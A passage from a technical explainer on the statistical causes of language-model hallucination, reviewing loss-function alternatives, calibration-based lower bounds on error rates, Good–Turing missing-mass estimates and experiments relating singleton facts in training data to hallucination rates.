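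Minimizing forward KL requires only samples from p, which the corpus supplies. Reverse KL may be the better objective for reducing false answers, but it requires the value of p(r) for each response the model produces, and nobody knows p(r).

### Attempts to change the loss

Several groups have kept the corpus and altered the loss so that improbable examples have less influence. Kang and Hashimoto examined 300 news headlines from Gigaword, a dataset for training programs to summarise articles, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the article text. For example, the headline of an article about a Microsoft software release included "Thursday", but the text didn't mention the day. A model that learns to assign such headlines a high probability must also learn to add days of the week to headlines for other articles. The headlines with added facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared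 with 20.5 for those that followed from the text.

Kang and Hashimoto therefore proposed loss truncation. The model first trains on everything, and then training continues without the fraction c of examples that have the highest loss. They proved that total variation satisfies

TV² ≤ ½ KL(p′‖p̂) + 2c + c²,

where p′ is the distribution of the remaining data. In the headline experiment they set c to 0.6. At that value, 2c + c² is 1.56, and since total variation can never exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing about the model they tested.

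In the experiment, truncation raised the quality score from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered the diversity score from 0.98 to 0.88. For a test of factual accuracy, the researchers added a selection step, which generated many headlines and chose at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. Crowd workers rated these headlines 3.79 on average, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines and 2.96 for ordinary sampling from a model trained with the usual loss. Combining truncation with the selection step cut the diversity score to 0.12. The workers didn't rate truncation alone, so we can't tell how much it contributed to the improvement. They also judged whether the article contained the information, not whether it was true, so "Thursday" may well have been the right day even if the article didn't mention it.

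Dropping examples with a high loss makes sense for Gigaword, where more than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained unsupported facts. It would be riskier in pretraining, because correct facts that the model lacks, such as an obscure person's birthday, also have a high loss, and truncation could remove them.

Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, started from total variation instead. They proved that the total variation between whole responses is at most the sum of the average total variations at each token, so a program can work on one token at a time. The true probabilities are still unknown, and their method, TaiLr, replaces them with a mixture of the observed token and the model's own distribution. In practice this multiplies each token's log loss by a weight,

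q / (γ + (1 − γ)q),

where q is the model's probability for the token and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, every weight is 1 and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 1, the weight is q, so a token to which the model gives 0.001 has a thousandth of its usual influence.

Ji and colleagues tested TaiLr on translation, headlines and stories. Compared with cross-entropy, it raised the translation score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, from 34.27 to 35.05. For stories, it raised the score on Mauve, which measures similarity between the distributions of human and generated text, from 56.42 to 64.64. Loss truncation scored only 45.35 on the stories. The best γ for stories was about 0.00001, at which a token with a probability of 0.001 still has a weight of 0.99. At that setting, TaiLr differs noticeably from cross-entropy only for tokens to which the model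 gives an extremely low probability.

Zhang and colleagues developed MixCE, which mixes forward cross-entropy with an approximation of reverse cross-entropy. They first constructed artificial languages in which each token depends only on the one before, so they knew p exactly. In one language with 1,000 tokens, half of all transitions between tokens were impossible. The model trained with forward KL gave impossible transitions an average probability of 0.00088 each, which adds up to roughly 44% after each token. With reverse KL, the total was about 0.06%, but the model matched p much less well overall. Its average Jensen–Shannon divergence from p, another measure of distance, was 0.685, compared with 0.293 for forward KL.

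The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. With text from Wikipedia, MixCE raised the Mauve score of the largest version they used from 0.75 to 0.95. Human judges preferred the MixCE model's output in 135 comparisons, preferred the ordinary model's in 85 and saw no difference in 95. The advantage on the automatic measures mostly disappeared when the researchers excluded the least probable tokens from sampling and tuned the cut-off carefully. Zhang and colleagues write that they are not sure whether MixCE improves factuality, and that the generated text certainly still contains falsehoods.

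At one extreme, both TaiLr and MixCE weight each token's log loss by q. This has the same effect on training as replacing −log q with −q, a loss that *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes as recently popular for fine-tuning and tests on long reasoning texts. For a one-token answer, the average of −q is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most common answer in the data. If 70 writers in 100 deny the myth about brains, a model that minimises −q will always deny it, whereas one trained with cross-entropy would repeat it in 30% of replies. If 70 in 100 believed the myth, using −q would raise the error rate from 70% to 100%. The loss therefore helps only when the majority is right, and it doesn't help with an unpublished birthday, for which the data contain no majority.

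The weighted losses between the extremes have a milder form of this bias. In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) derived the distribution that minimises TaiLr's loss, which isn't p. With two possible answers and γ = 0.1, their formula turns true probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 into about 0.74 and 0.26.

Verine and colleagues describe the effect of a loss in terms of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's output that has a nonzero probability under p, and recall is the share of p that the model can produce. If V consists of exactly the responses that p can produce, precision is 1 − p̂(E). They argue that loss truncation, TaiLr and the related method GOLD all favour precision over recall, and they designed new losses that favour recall. When they fine-tuned the small model Olmo-1B to write stories, ordinary training gave an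 estimated precision of 81.4% and a recall of 8.9%. GOLD raised precision to 99.3% but lowered recall to 0.2%.

In a second task, the model wrote short Python programs to solve mathematical problems, and precision was the share that gave the right answer. Of the tests in these studies, this one comes closest to measuring truth. After ordinary training, 42.0% of the programs were correct. With two of the losses that favour recall, this fell to 30.1% and 6.4%, although the models solved more additional problems when they had a hundred attempts at each. On this evidence, the choice of loss can change the error rate a great deal, but fewer errors tend to come with less variety.

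### Validity against breadth

The trade-off between errors and variety extends beyond particular losses. Kalai and colleagues cite two theoretical studies, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and co-workers (2025), on the conflict between consistency (avoiding invalid outputs) and breadth (producing the full range of valid ones). They summarize the studies as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce invalid outputs or miss part of the valid range, a failure called mode collapse.

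A small example shows why avoiding errors can conflict with producing every valid answer. Suppose a learner sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 and 16 and has to produce more numbers from the same set, which could be the powers of two or all the even numbers. Producing 32 is safe either way. Producing 6 is an error if the set is the powers of two, but a learner that produces only powers of two will miss 6 if the set is all the even numbers. With only two candidate sets, a few more random examples would probably settle which is correct, but a learner of a language has vastly more candidates to tell apart.

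In this example, the learner lacks the information needed to determine V, and no change to the loss function supplies it. The loss only affects whether an uncertain model outputs 6.

How much the trade-off matters depends on the question. A model that always gives the same story idea is a poor assistant, because many other ideas would be good too. But a model loses no useful breadth by always giving the right date when asked for someone's birthday, since that question has only one right answer.

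### Do optimal models still hallucinate?

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Hallucinations Bad Estimations?* that a model will hallucinate even if it has unlimited capacity and minimises its true loss, because minimising a loss means averaging over the possible answers. If that were true of language models, closing the gap entirely would not be enough to prevent errors.

The definition of δ-hallucination uses a hidden variable Z, which divides the possible answers into groups. If the prompt asks for a picture of an animal, for instance, the groups could be cats and dogs. An output is a δ-hallucination if its probability (or probability density, for continuous outputs) is at most δ in every group, so an output is acceptable if this value is above δ in at least one group.

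Liu and colleagues first consider a model that returns a single estimate and minimises the expected squared error. The best estimate is then the mean of the possible answers. Suppose the prompt is "Name a year in which a world war began", and half of all answers are 1914 and half are 1939. The best estimate is 1926.5, which isn't a valid answer. They prove the general case by constructing groups of normally distributed answers whose overall mean is zero, with zero improbable in every group. For two equally likely groups with means of −4 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the density at zero is about 0.0001 in both groups, compared with 0.4 at their centres.

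The proof is sound for squared error, but the definition doesn't fit text well. If a group contains a thousand equally likely ways of phrasing a correct answer, each has a probability of 0.001, and they all count as δ-hallucinations when δ is 0.01. A long response has a tiny probability even if it is accurate. But a myth that everyone in one group repeats in the same words has a probability of 1 in that group, so it doesn't count as a hallucination.

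Liu and colleagues also give a lower bound on how often the optimal estimate δ-hallucinates, though they acknowledge that it is loose. The bound is a product with one factor for each group, so it can be very small when there are many groups. Its proof also multiplies the probabilities that the estimate misses each group, as if these events were independent. But the estimate is an average that depends on all the groups, so independence between the groups isn't enough to justify this step.

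In the first of three experiments, a small transformer received the labels of several coins with different chances of landing heads and learned to predict the total number of heads. A lower training loss was not associated with a higher conditional probability for the model's predictions.

The second experiment fine-tuned two Qwen chat models on 300 open-ended questions with two answers each, then measured how closely the models' answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers, resembled common wrong answers. After four passes through the data, the resemblance rose from 0.198 to between 0.245 and 0.254 for the smaller model, and from 0.187 to between 0.210 and 0.217 for the larger one. However, the measure compares strings of characters, so the correct answer "People don't use only a tenth of their brains" closely resembles the wrong answer "People use only a tenth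 of their brains". The models also trained on different questions from those in the test, so a low training loss didn't make them optimal for the test.

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it on photographs of cats and dogs and marked out a region for each animal that contained 90% of its real test images. A generated image counted as a hallucination if it fell outside both regions. As the training loss decreased, the hallucination rate fluctuated and didn't approach zero. But because each region leaves out about 10% of the real images of its animal, even a program that reproduced the true distribution perfectly could have a measured hallucination rate of up to about 10%.

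Liu and colleagues say in an appendix that their results still hold for cross-entropy, which language models minimise instead of squared error. They represent each possible answer as a list of probabilities. With two answers, the lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and if both answers are equally common, the list that minimises cross-entropy is their average, (0.5, 0.5). They then place a narrow normal distribution around each original list and show that the average is improbable under both.

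This judges the list of probabilities, not a response drawn from it. A model with the list (0.5, 0.5) for 1914 and 1939 gives each answer half the time, and both are valid. It never outputs their mean, 1926.5. In general, if p contains no errors and p̂ matches it exactly, sampling from p̂ produces no errors. Greedy decoding doesn't either, because every token it chooses begins at least one continuation that p allows. The averaging argument therefore applies to systems that return a mean, but not to an optimal language model that generates its answers from p̂.

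A language model can still blend valid answers if its conditional probabilities are wrong. Suppose the valid answers are 1914 and 1939, each equally likely, and the model writes years one digit at a time. After "19" it correctly gives 1 and 3 equal probability, but it then gives 4 and 9 equal probability whichever digit it chose. It therefore produces 1914, 1919, 1934 and 1939 equally often, and half of its answers are false. The KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. A divergence of that size allows a false-answer rate of at most 50%, so in this case the whole gap comes from probability given to false answers.

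## Calibration, and why a calibrated base model makes errors

No model trained on a finite corpus matches p exactly, but pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. Calibration is weaker than matching p because it only requires the model's probabilities to be right on average, not for each response. A calibrated model still makes errors if it can't distinguish valid responses from false ones.

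### Two meanings of calibration

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Dawid (1982) called a forecaster calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) points out that a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is also calibrated.

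Calibration has two meanings for language models. Calibration of confidence compares how confident a model is in its answers with how often they are right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration of generated text compares how often the model produces statements with how often the source does. If the model generates each statement in some group with probability 0.001, those statements should have an average probability of 0.001 under the source distribution p.

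A model with well-calibrated confidence can still hallucinate often. Kalai and colleagues (2026) give two extreme cases. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that is always right but reports 0% confidence has the largest possible error. The theorems that connect calibration with hallucination concern generated text.

On a multiple-choice test, the two meanings of calibration are nearly the same, because the response is a single letter and its probability is also the model's confidence in it. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on such a test as evidence that base models are calibrated. Kalai and Vempala show the same measurements but note that multiple-choice calibration is not the generative calibration they study, so the evidence is indirect.

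Trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are calibrated for single tokens but mostly generate gibberish. Kalai and Vempala therefore define calibration for pieces of information rather than for tokens, adding up the probabilities of all the texts that express the same piece. They concede that this may be impossible to compute for a real model.

### Averaging p over equally probable responses

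Kalai and Vempala define calibration by grouping responses that have the same value of p̂. In each group B, they replace each response's true probability with the group's average, p(B)/|B|, where |B| is the number of responses in the group. The model is calibrated if p̂ equals this averaged version of p, and its miscalibration is the total variation distance between the two.

Take "Name an animal" again, with "teapot" as the only error. The first row of the table shows p.

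| Model | dog | cat | horse | teapot | Miscalibration | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals p | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't distinguish "cat" from "horse" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't distinguish "horse" from "teapot" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| Gives everything the same probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 25% |
| Swaps "dog" and "horse" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
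| Always says "dog" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Four of the models are calibrated, and two of those make errors. Those two group "teapot" with a valid response, so the averaging gives "teapot" a share of that response's probability. When p contains no errors, a calibrated model can err only by grouping an error with a valid response.

The definition becomes too strict if no two responses have exactly the same p̂. Every group then has one member, and only a model with p̂ = p is calibrated. Kalai and Vempala therefore also allow wider groups of responses with similar p̂, where each group holds about the same share of the model's output.

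### A weaker requirement, δ

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues needs much less. Let |V| and |E| be the numbers of valid and false responses, and let A be the set of responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. The measure of miscalibration is

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|.

It compares only two numbers, the share of the model's output that falls in A and the share of the source's text that does.

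A model can have δ = 0 without having learned anything. A birthday prompt has 366 plausible responses, counting "I don't know". If a model gives each a probability of 1/366, no response is above the threshold of 1/364, so the set A is empty and both shares and δ are zero. The same happens with any uniform distribution over the plausible responses, because 1/(|V| + |E|) is always smaller than 1/|E|.

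### Why pretraining makes δ small

Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every response in A by a factor s, and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. The cross-entropy changes by

log(1 − p̂(A) + s p̂(A)) − p(A) log s.

At s = 1 the model is unchanged, and the slope of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A), whose absolute value is δ. If δ isn't zero, a slightly larger or smaller s lowers the loss, so the model has not yet reached a minimum. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT, gives the full calculation.

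This can make a cautious model produce more errors. Suppose that 70% of the writers in the source correctly give a certain person's birthday and 30% say they don't know it. A model that has no information about the date replies "I don't know" with probability 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the 365 dates, so about 1% of its replies are false. A contains only "I don't know", so δ is 0.99 − 0.30 = 0.69. Lowering the probability of "I don't know" to 0.30 reduces the cross-entropy by 2.6 nats, but the model then names a date in 70% of its replies, and nearly all of those dates are wrong.

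The argument requires a model flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment, and training that gets close to a minimum of the loss on the source p, not only on the collected texts. For the model that recites its error-free corpus, A typically consists of the recited texts, so p̂(A) = 1. But p(A) is smaller than 1 by the missing mass, which is the true probability of everything absent from the training sample. This model makes no errors, but its δ equals the missing mass.

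Kalai and colleagues say that an auditor can trivially estimate δ by comparing how many training samples and how many generated texts lie above the threshold. If 480 of 1,000 samples from the source and 520 of 1,000 generated texts lie above it, the estimate is 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.02. The auditor doesn't have to know which texts are true. But the reciting model gives every training text a high probability, so comparing with training samples would put its δ at zero. The auditor therefore needs texts from the same source that the model did not train on. The auditor also needs |E| to set the threshold, and |E| is 364 for a birthday but unknown for most kinds of text.

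### Generating is at least as hard as classifying

Kalai and colleagues derive the error rate from a simpler task, the is-it-valid problem, in which a classifier labels a response valid or false. Half of the test cases come from p, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly from E. In the 2025 paper's illustration, "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" is a valid case and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is an error.

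Any language model can do this job if we label a response valid when its p̂ is above 1/|E|, that is, when it belongs to A. Let m be the share of test cases that this classifier gets wrong. Then, if p(E) = 0,

p̂(E) ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The proof treats the responses inside and outside A separately.

Inside A, the classifier's mistakes are the false responses. Each appears as a test case with probability 1/(2|E|), and the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. So the model's probability of generating an error inside A is at least twice the rate at which the classifier makes these mistakes.

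Outside A, the mistakes are the valid responses. Half of the test cases come from p, which contains only valid responses, so twice the rate of these mistakes equals the probability p assigns to the region outside A. The model assigns this region at least that probability minus δ. Valid responses account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability there, because there are at most |V| of them and the model assigns each at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors. Adding the parts inside and outside A gives the inequality.

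For a birthday missing from the training data, |V| = 2 and |E| = 364. If p̂ is uniform over the 365 dates, each date has probability 1/365, just under the threshold, so the classifier rejects every response. It misclassifies only the valid responses, so m = 0.5. Since A is empty, δ = 0. The bound is 1 − 2/364 = 0.9945, and the actual error rate is 364/365, or 0.9973.

Now suppose that 30% of the source's writers abstain, and the model has learned to abstain equally often, with the other 0.7 of its probability spread over the dates. The classifier accepts "I don't know" and rejects the right date, so m = 0.35, and δ is zero again. The bound is 0.6945 and the actual error rate is 0.698. In the 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues reject the conjecture that an error-free corpus that includes abstentions would resolve most hallucinations. In this example the abstentions remove only 30% of the errors,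 because the model copies how often people abstain but has no information about when it should abstain itself.

If the model always answers "I don't know", δ rises to 0.7 and the bound falls just below zero, which is consistent with an error rate of zero.

Horokh and Rizzo also check the inequality for a model that picks a valid response uniformly at random. If there are fewer valid responses than errors, A is exactly V, so δ = 0 and the classifier makes no mistakes. This model is calibrated in the weak sense and never errs. So calibration alone doesn't produce errors, and the bound only becomes positive if the model also fails to separate valid responses from false ones. The 2025 claim by Kalai and colleagues that models which do not err must not be calibrated holds for facts such as unseen birthdays, where m is large, but not for every model.

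The bound is also useless when there are few ways to be wrong. For a yes-or-no question with abstention allowed, |V| = 2 and |E| = 1, so the bound is never above zero. The general theorem covers many prompts by using the largest |V| and the smallest |E| among them. It assumes training prompts come from the same distribution as users' prompts. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails.

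### The missing-mass bound

Kalai and Vempala had earlier reached a similar conclusion without a classifier. Their example is a sentence reporting what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday, where and why. A model trained on many true sentences of this kind can easily write another, but an invented one is almost certainly false.

Let U be the set of plausible statements that don't occur in the training data, so that p(U) is the missing mass, and let K be the largest number of facts there could be. As Das and Srivastava restate the result, the following holds with probability at least 1 − ε:

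hallucination rate ≥ p(U) − miscalibration − 2K/(ε|U|).

A calibrated model gives unseen statements roughly the probability they have in the source, p(U). The data don't indicate which of them are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to false statements. Suppose there are a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, the missing mass is 20%, and we want to be 99% certain. The last term is then 0.0002, so a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates in at least 19.98% of its statements. With a miscalibration of 0.05, the minimum is 14.98%.

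Nobody can observe p(U) directly, so Kalai and Vempala estimate it as the share of training facts that occur exactly once. They also show that the lower bound on the hallucination rate can't be made much higher. For example, if the estimate is 20%, a program can recite a random fact from the training data 80% of the time and pick a random unseen statement the other 20%. With enough data, this program is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at most 20% of the time.

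### What the bound assumes

Kalai and Vempala's model generates statements without a prompt, so there is no question for it to decline. The framework has an "empty fact" for documents that contain no statement of the relevant kind, but it doesn't represent "I don't know" as a reply. This is a serious gap because most people encounter hallucinations when they ask a chatbot something. The classification argument covers this case, since it allows prompts and counts an abstention as valid.

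The most important premise is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. This is reasonable for Alexa Wilkins's lunches unless she eats the same thing every day, but it fails for statements that follow from a rule. The inequality 572 < 120523 may never have appeared in a corpus, but a model that has learned how numbers work can still identify it as true. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about arithmetic. They also prove a version in which the most likely unseen statement can be up to r times as likely as the average one, which makes the last term r times as large. With r = 1,000 in the example above, that term grows from 0.0002 to 0.2 and cancels the whole missing mass.

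False statements must also vastly outnumber facts for the bound to be informative. For birthdays the ratio is only 364 to 1, so K/|U| is at least 1/365. At 99% certainty, the last term is about 0.55 or more, so the bound guarantees nothing when the missing mass is 20%. The classification bound works better here because its corresponding term is only 2/364.

The remaining premises describe an ideal corpus, in which documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, each contains at most one arbitrary fact, and none contains a falsehood. Kalai and Vempala admit that some departures from this ideal could help a model. For instance, models might hallucinate less when documents contain several facts, and then the bound wouldn't apply.

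Das and Srivastava ask whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. Under the same premises, an unseen statement is true with probability at most K/|U|, which is one in a million in the example above. So we should expect at least 99.9999% of the probability a model gives to unseen statements to fall on falsehoods, whether or not the model is calibrated. Changing the probabilities helps only if it lowers the total probability of unseen statements, which Das and Srivastava call the innovation rate.

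One experiment tested the idea on small models that predict each word from the one to six words before it. The models were trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. A human and four language models judged whether each generated text could be a review. For every judge, the share of texts that failed closely tracked the share that were new. This shows that small models write badly when they stop copying. It is weak evidence about plausible falsehoods, because the judges assessed whether a text read like a review, not whether it was true.

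### Must language models hallucinate?

The result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies only to calibrated models, though readers can easily overlook that word in the title. Kalai and Vempala write that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", and the 2025 paper limits inevitability to base models. Even for base models, the theorems apply only to facts that the model can't work out from its data.

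We can rearrange the missing-mass bound to say that the hallucination rate and the miscalibration together add up to at least the missing mass, apart from the small term. If the missing mass is 20%, a model that hallucinates in 5% of its statements must have a miscalibration of about 15% or more. The 2026 article accepts this consequence. Aligned models, it says, "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". Vempala, in a talk on his work with Kalai and colleagues, sees no reason in principle why post-training couldn't bring hallucination down to zero. (How post-training changes calibration in practice is a separate question.)

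Poor calibration reduces errors only if it moves probability to abstentions or to facts the model has learned. Moving probability from one unseen date to another doesn't help. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns reduced hallucination by deliberately shifting probability towards well-learned facts.

### Why honest confidence is compatible with poor calibration

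It is consistent to want an assistant that is poorly calibrated and whose stated confidence is accurate, because the two demands concern different quantities. Suppose a source contains equally common questions about the birthdays of 1,000 people, and its writers always give the right date. A model has learned 800 of the dates and has no information about the other 200.

The calibrated base model gives the right date for 800 questions and guesses on the other 200, so almost 20% of its answers are false. Its δ is zero because the 800 right dates make up 80% of both its output and the source. After post-training, the model replies "I don't know" to the other 200 questions and makes no errors. All of its responses, including the abstentions, now lie in A, but only 80% of the source's text does, so δ is 0.2.

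The assistant's confidence can still be perfectly accurate. If we ask for its best guess and how sure it is, it can report nearly 100% for the 800 dates and 1/365 for each of the other 200, and its guesses will be correct at about those rates. We have to ask because p̂ now gives "I don't know" all the probability on those 200 questions and no longer shows the model's confidence in any date.

The assistant departs from the source because the writers knew all 1,000 dates and the model learned only 800. A base model imitates how those writers answer, even on the 200 questions whose dates it didn't learn. Vempala recommends what he calls behavioral calibration, in which a model abstains whenever its confidence is below a target that depends on the context. With a target of 50%, the assistant would answer the 800 questions and decline the 200. This works only if its confidence is accurate enough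 to separate the two groups.

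## Missing, rare and false facts in the training data

In the example of the 1,000 birthdays, we assumed that the model had learned 800 dates and had no information about the other 200. Nobody has such a count for a real corpus, because the missing facts don't appear in it. The number of facts that appear only once still gives a good estimate of how much is missing, and it limits how low a calibrated base model's error rate can go. Facts that do appear in the corpus cause errors too, if the corpus mentions them rarely, states them incorrectly or is out of date.

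### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a corpus consists of ten birthday notices. Four are about Ada, three about Boris, and one each about Chen, Dana and Emil. The missing mass is the probability that an eleventh notice from the same source is about somebody new. Alan Turing estimated it as the share of items that occur exactly once, which here is 3/10. I. J. Good published this estimate in a 1953 paper on the frequencies of species.

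To see why this works, take out one notice at a time and check whether the name occurs among the other nine. Chen, Dana and Emil don't, so three notices in ten are new relative to the rest, and an eleventh should be new about as often. On average, the estimate exceeds the missing mass by at most 1/N, where N is the number of items. A single estimate can be further off. In the supplement to their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues restate a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz (2003), by which the error is at most

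1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

with probability at least 1 − γ. At 95% confidence, this comes to 0.005 for a million items and 0.05 for ten thousand. For ten items it is greater than 1, so the 0.3 above is only an illustration.

The estimate gives only a total probability. The 0.3 could be split among three people with a probability of 0.1 each, or among 3,000 people with 0.0001 each. The estimate also requires the notices to be independent samples. If ten websites copy Chen's notice, the corpus has 20 items and only two singletons, so the estimate falls to 0.1, even though the copies contain no information about the missing people.

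### The Arbitrary Facts theorem

Kalai and colleagues turn this estimate into a lower bound on the error rate for what they call arbitrary facts. In their model, each prompt c appears with probability μ(c) and has a set of possible answers, such as the 365 dates for a birthday. The right answer to each prompt is drawn uniformly at random from its set, independently of the other prompts, so one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. As before, the source either gives the right answer or abstains. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts answered exactly once in the training data, not counting abstentions, divided by the number of training examples, N.

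The theorem (number 2 in the 2025 paper and number 3 in the 2026 article) holds with probability at least 99% for any learning algorithm:

p̂(E) ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers for any prompt (364 for birthdays), and δ is the weak measure of miscalibration from the previous section.

The algorithm never sees the answers that are missing from its data, so the proof can treat those birthdays as if they were picked at random after training. Whatever probabilities the model assigns, the classifier built from them then misjudges the missing birthdays half the time on average. Twice its misclassification rate is therefore at least about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. The term with √N allows for chance deviations from the average. It would have to be larger if a very common question could be missing from the data,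 but this hardly ever happens. With a million examples, any question that the source answers with a probability above about 20 in a million will almost certainly appear in the data.

A matching upper bound shows that the lower bound can't be raised much. An efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model (δ = 0) for which, again with probability at least 99%,

p̂(E) ≤ sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N,

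where |E| is now the largest number of wrong answers. The algorithm memorises every answer in the data. For the remaining prompts it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. (It has to know how often the source abstains on each prompt, which the theorem takes as given.)

For birthdays and a singleton rate of 20%, the two bounds are as follows.

| Training examples | Allowance for bad luck | Lower bound on the error rate | Upper bound for the memorising algorithm |
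|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | none (below zero) | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.118 | 0.077 − δ | 0.212 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.180 − δ | 0.201 |

Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem in a rule of thumb: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The rule applies to large samples. At a million examples the theorem guarantees less than half of that rate, and below roughly 330,000 examples it guarantees nothing. The rule also doesn't specify the denominator, but the theorem divides by the number of examples. In the ten-notice corpus, three birthdays appear once, so the rate is three out of ten, or 30%, even though they make up 60% of the five birthdays. For the capitals of countries the rate is close to zero because every capital appears many times, and language models rarely get capitals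 wrong.

The singletons themselves don't have to cause errors. The memorising algorithm has stored the birthdays of Chen, Dana and Emil and errs only on people who are missing from its data. We can use the singleton rate to estimate how many questions will be about such people.

### Rare facts in trained models

Real models need to see a fact more than once to learn it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) tested models of up to 176 billion parameters on trivia questions. Accuracy rose with the number of pretraining documents that mentioned both the people, places or things in the question and those in its answer, and the paper calls this relationship causal as well as correlational. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimates that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to be competitive on questions with little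 support in the training data. Giving a model retrieved documents to read made it less dependent on what it had seen in training.

If accuracy keeps rising after a fact's first mention, a trained model also gets some facts wrong that the memorising algorithm would get right, so its error rate can be well above the missing mass. The 2022 study's estimate about scale applies to models of that period answering from memory. The study's count is also only a rough measure of support, since a document can name both a person and a town without saying that the person was born there.

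In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns varied the singleton rate directly in a controlled experiment. They started from lists of true facts and gave each fact a random number of copies, drawn from a Pareto distribution, so that a few facts got a great many copies and most got few. By changing the shape of the distribution and then sampling from the copies, they could produce training sets with almost any singleton rate.

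Their simplest models were bigram models. Each fact was a list of six entries from the film database IMDb (actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year), and the model predicted each entry from the one before it. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which the missing-mass bound requires when hallucination rises only half as fast as the singleton rate.

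These results agree with the theory, but they also have other causes. A bigram model that has just produced the genre "drama" draws the year from all the dramas in its data, whichever film it named, so it can misdate even a film it has seen a hundred times. A sample with few singletons also tends to consist of a few facts repeated very often, which leaves the model fewer facts to confuse. Miao and Kearns trained on 10,000 examples, and at that sample size the Arbitrary Facts theorem guarantees nothing. They say that they use the bound as a guide and don't check it strictly.

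They then fine-tuned four small language models (two versions each of T5 and GPT-2) on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer. The singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The researchers measured the hallucination rate, which was the share of false statements in text the models produced freely, and the inaccuracy, which was the share of wrong answers to prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is". The models learned faster, hallucinated less and recalled more when there were few singletons.

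### What repeating examples does

Miao and Kearns also tried to reduce hallucination without changing the singleton rate of the underlying sample. For the last third of training, they repeated a randomly chosen 5% of the examples ten times each, so these made up about a third of the training data in that phase. With T5-Small and a singleton rate of about 28%, the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while miscalibration rose. Inaccuracy dipped slightly and then stayed near its previous level, whereas it kept falling slowly without the repetition.

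The effect of repetition depended on its timing in training and on the kind of model. T5 reads its whole input in both directions before it writes, while GPT-2 works strictly from left to right, as today's chatbots generally do. Late repetition reduced hallucination in both T5 models but increased it in both GPT-2 models. Repetition helped GPT-2 only at the start of training, when it reduced hallucination by 8–10%. Repetition at both ends of training did little for any model. The headline figure of 40% therefore comes from T5, a kind of model that today's chatbots generally don't use.

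Miao and Kearns attribute the improvement to a shift in confidence. The model becomes overconfident about the repeated facts, so it produces them more often and produces uncertain statements, which include most of its falsehoods, less often. Suppose a model recites biographies it has learned in 70% of its texts and invents the other 30%. If repetition raises the 70% to 82%, the hallucination rate falls from 30% to 18%, a relative drop of 40%, although the model hasn't learned any more biographies. This doesn't help a user who asks about a particular person, which is consistent with the nearly unchanged inaccuracy on prompted questions. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might insert the repeated facts where they don't belong.

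They present the result as a challenge to the common practice of removing duplicates from training data. Whether duplicates help depends on where they come from. If independent writers mention the same birthday, the second mention is evidence that the source repeats facts, and the missing mass is probably small. But if a developer copies every document once, the singleton rate drops to zero while the missing mass does not change.

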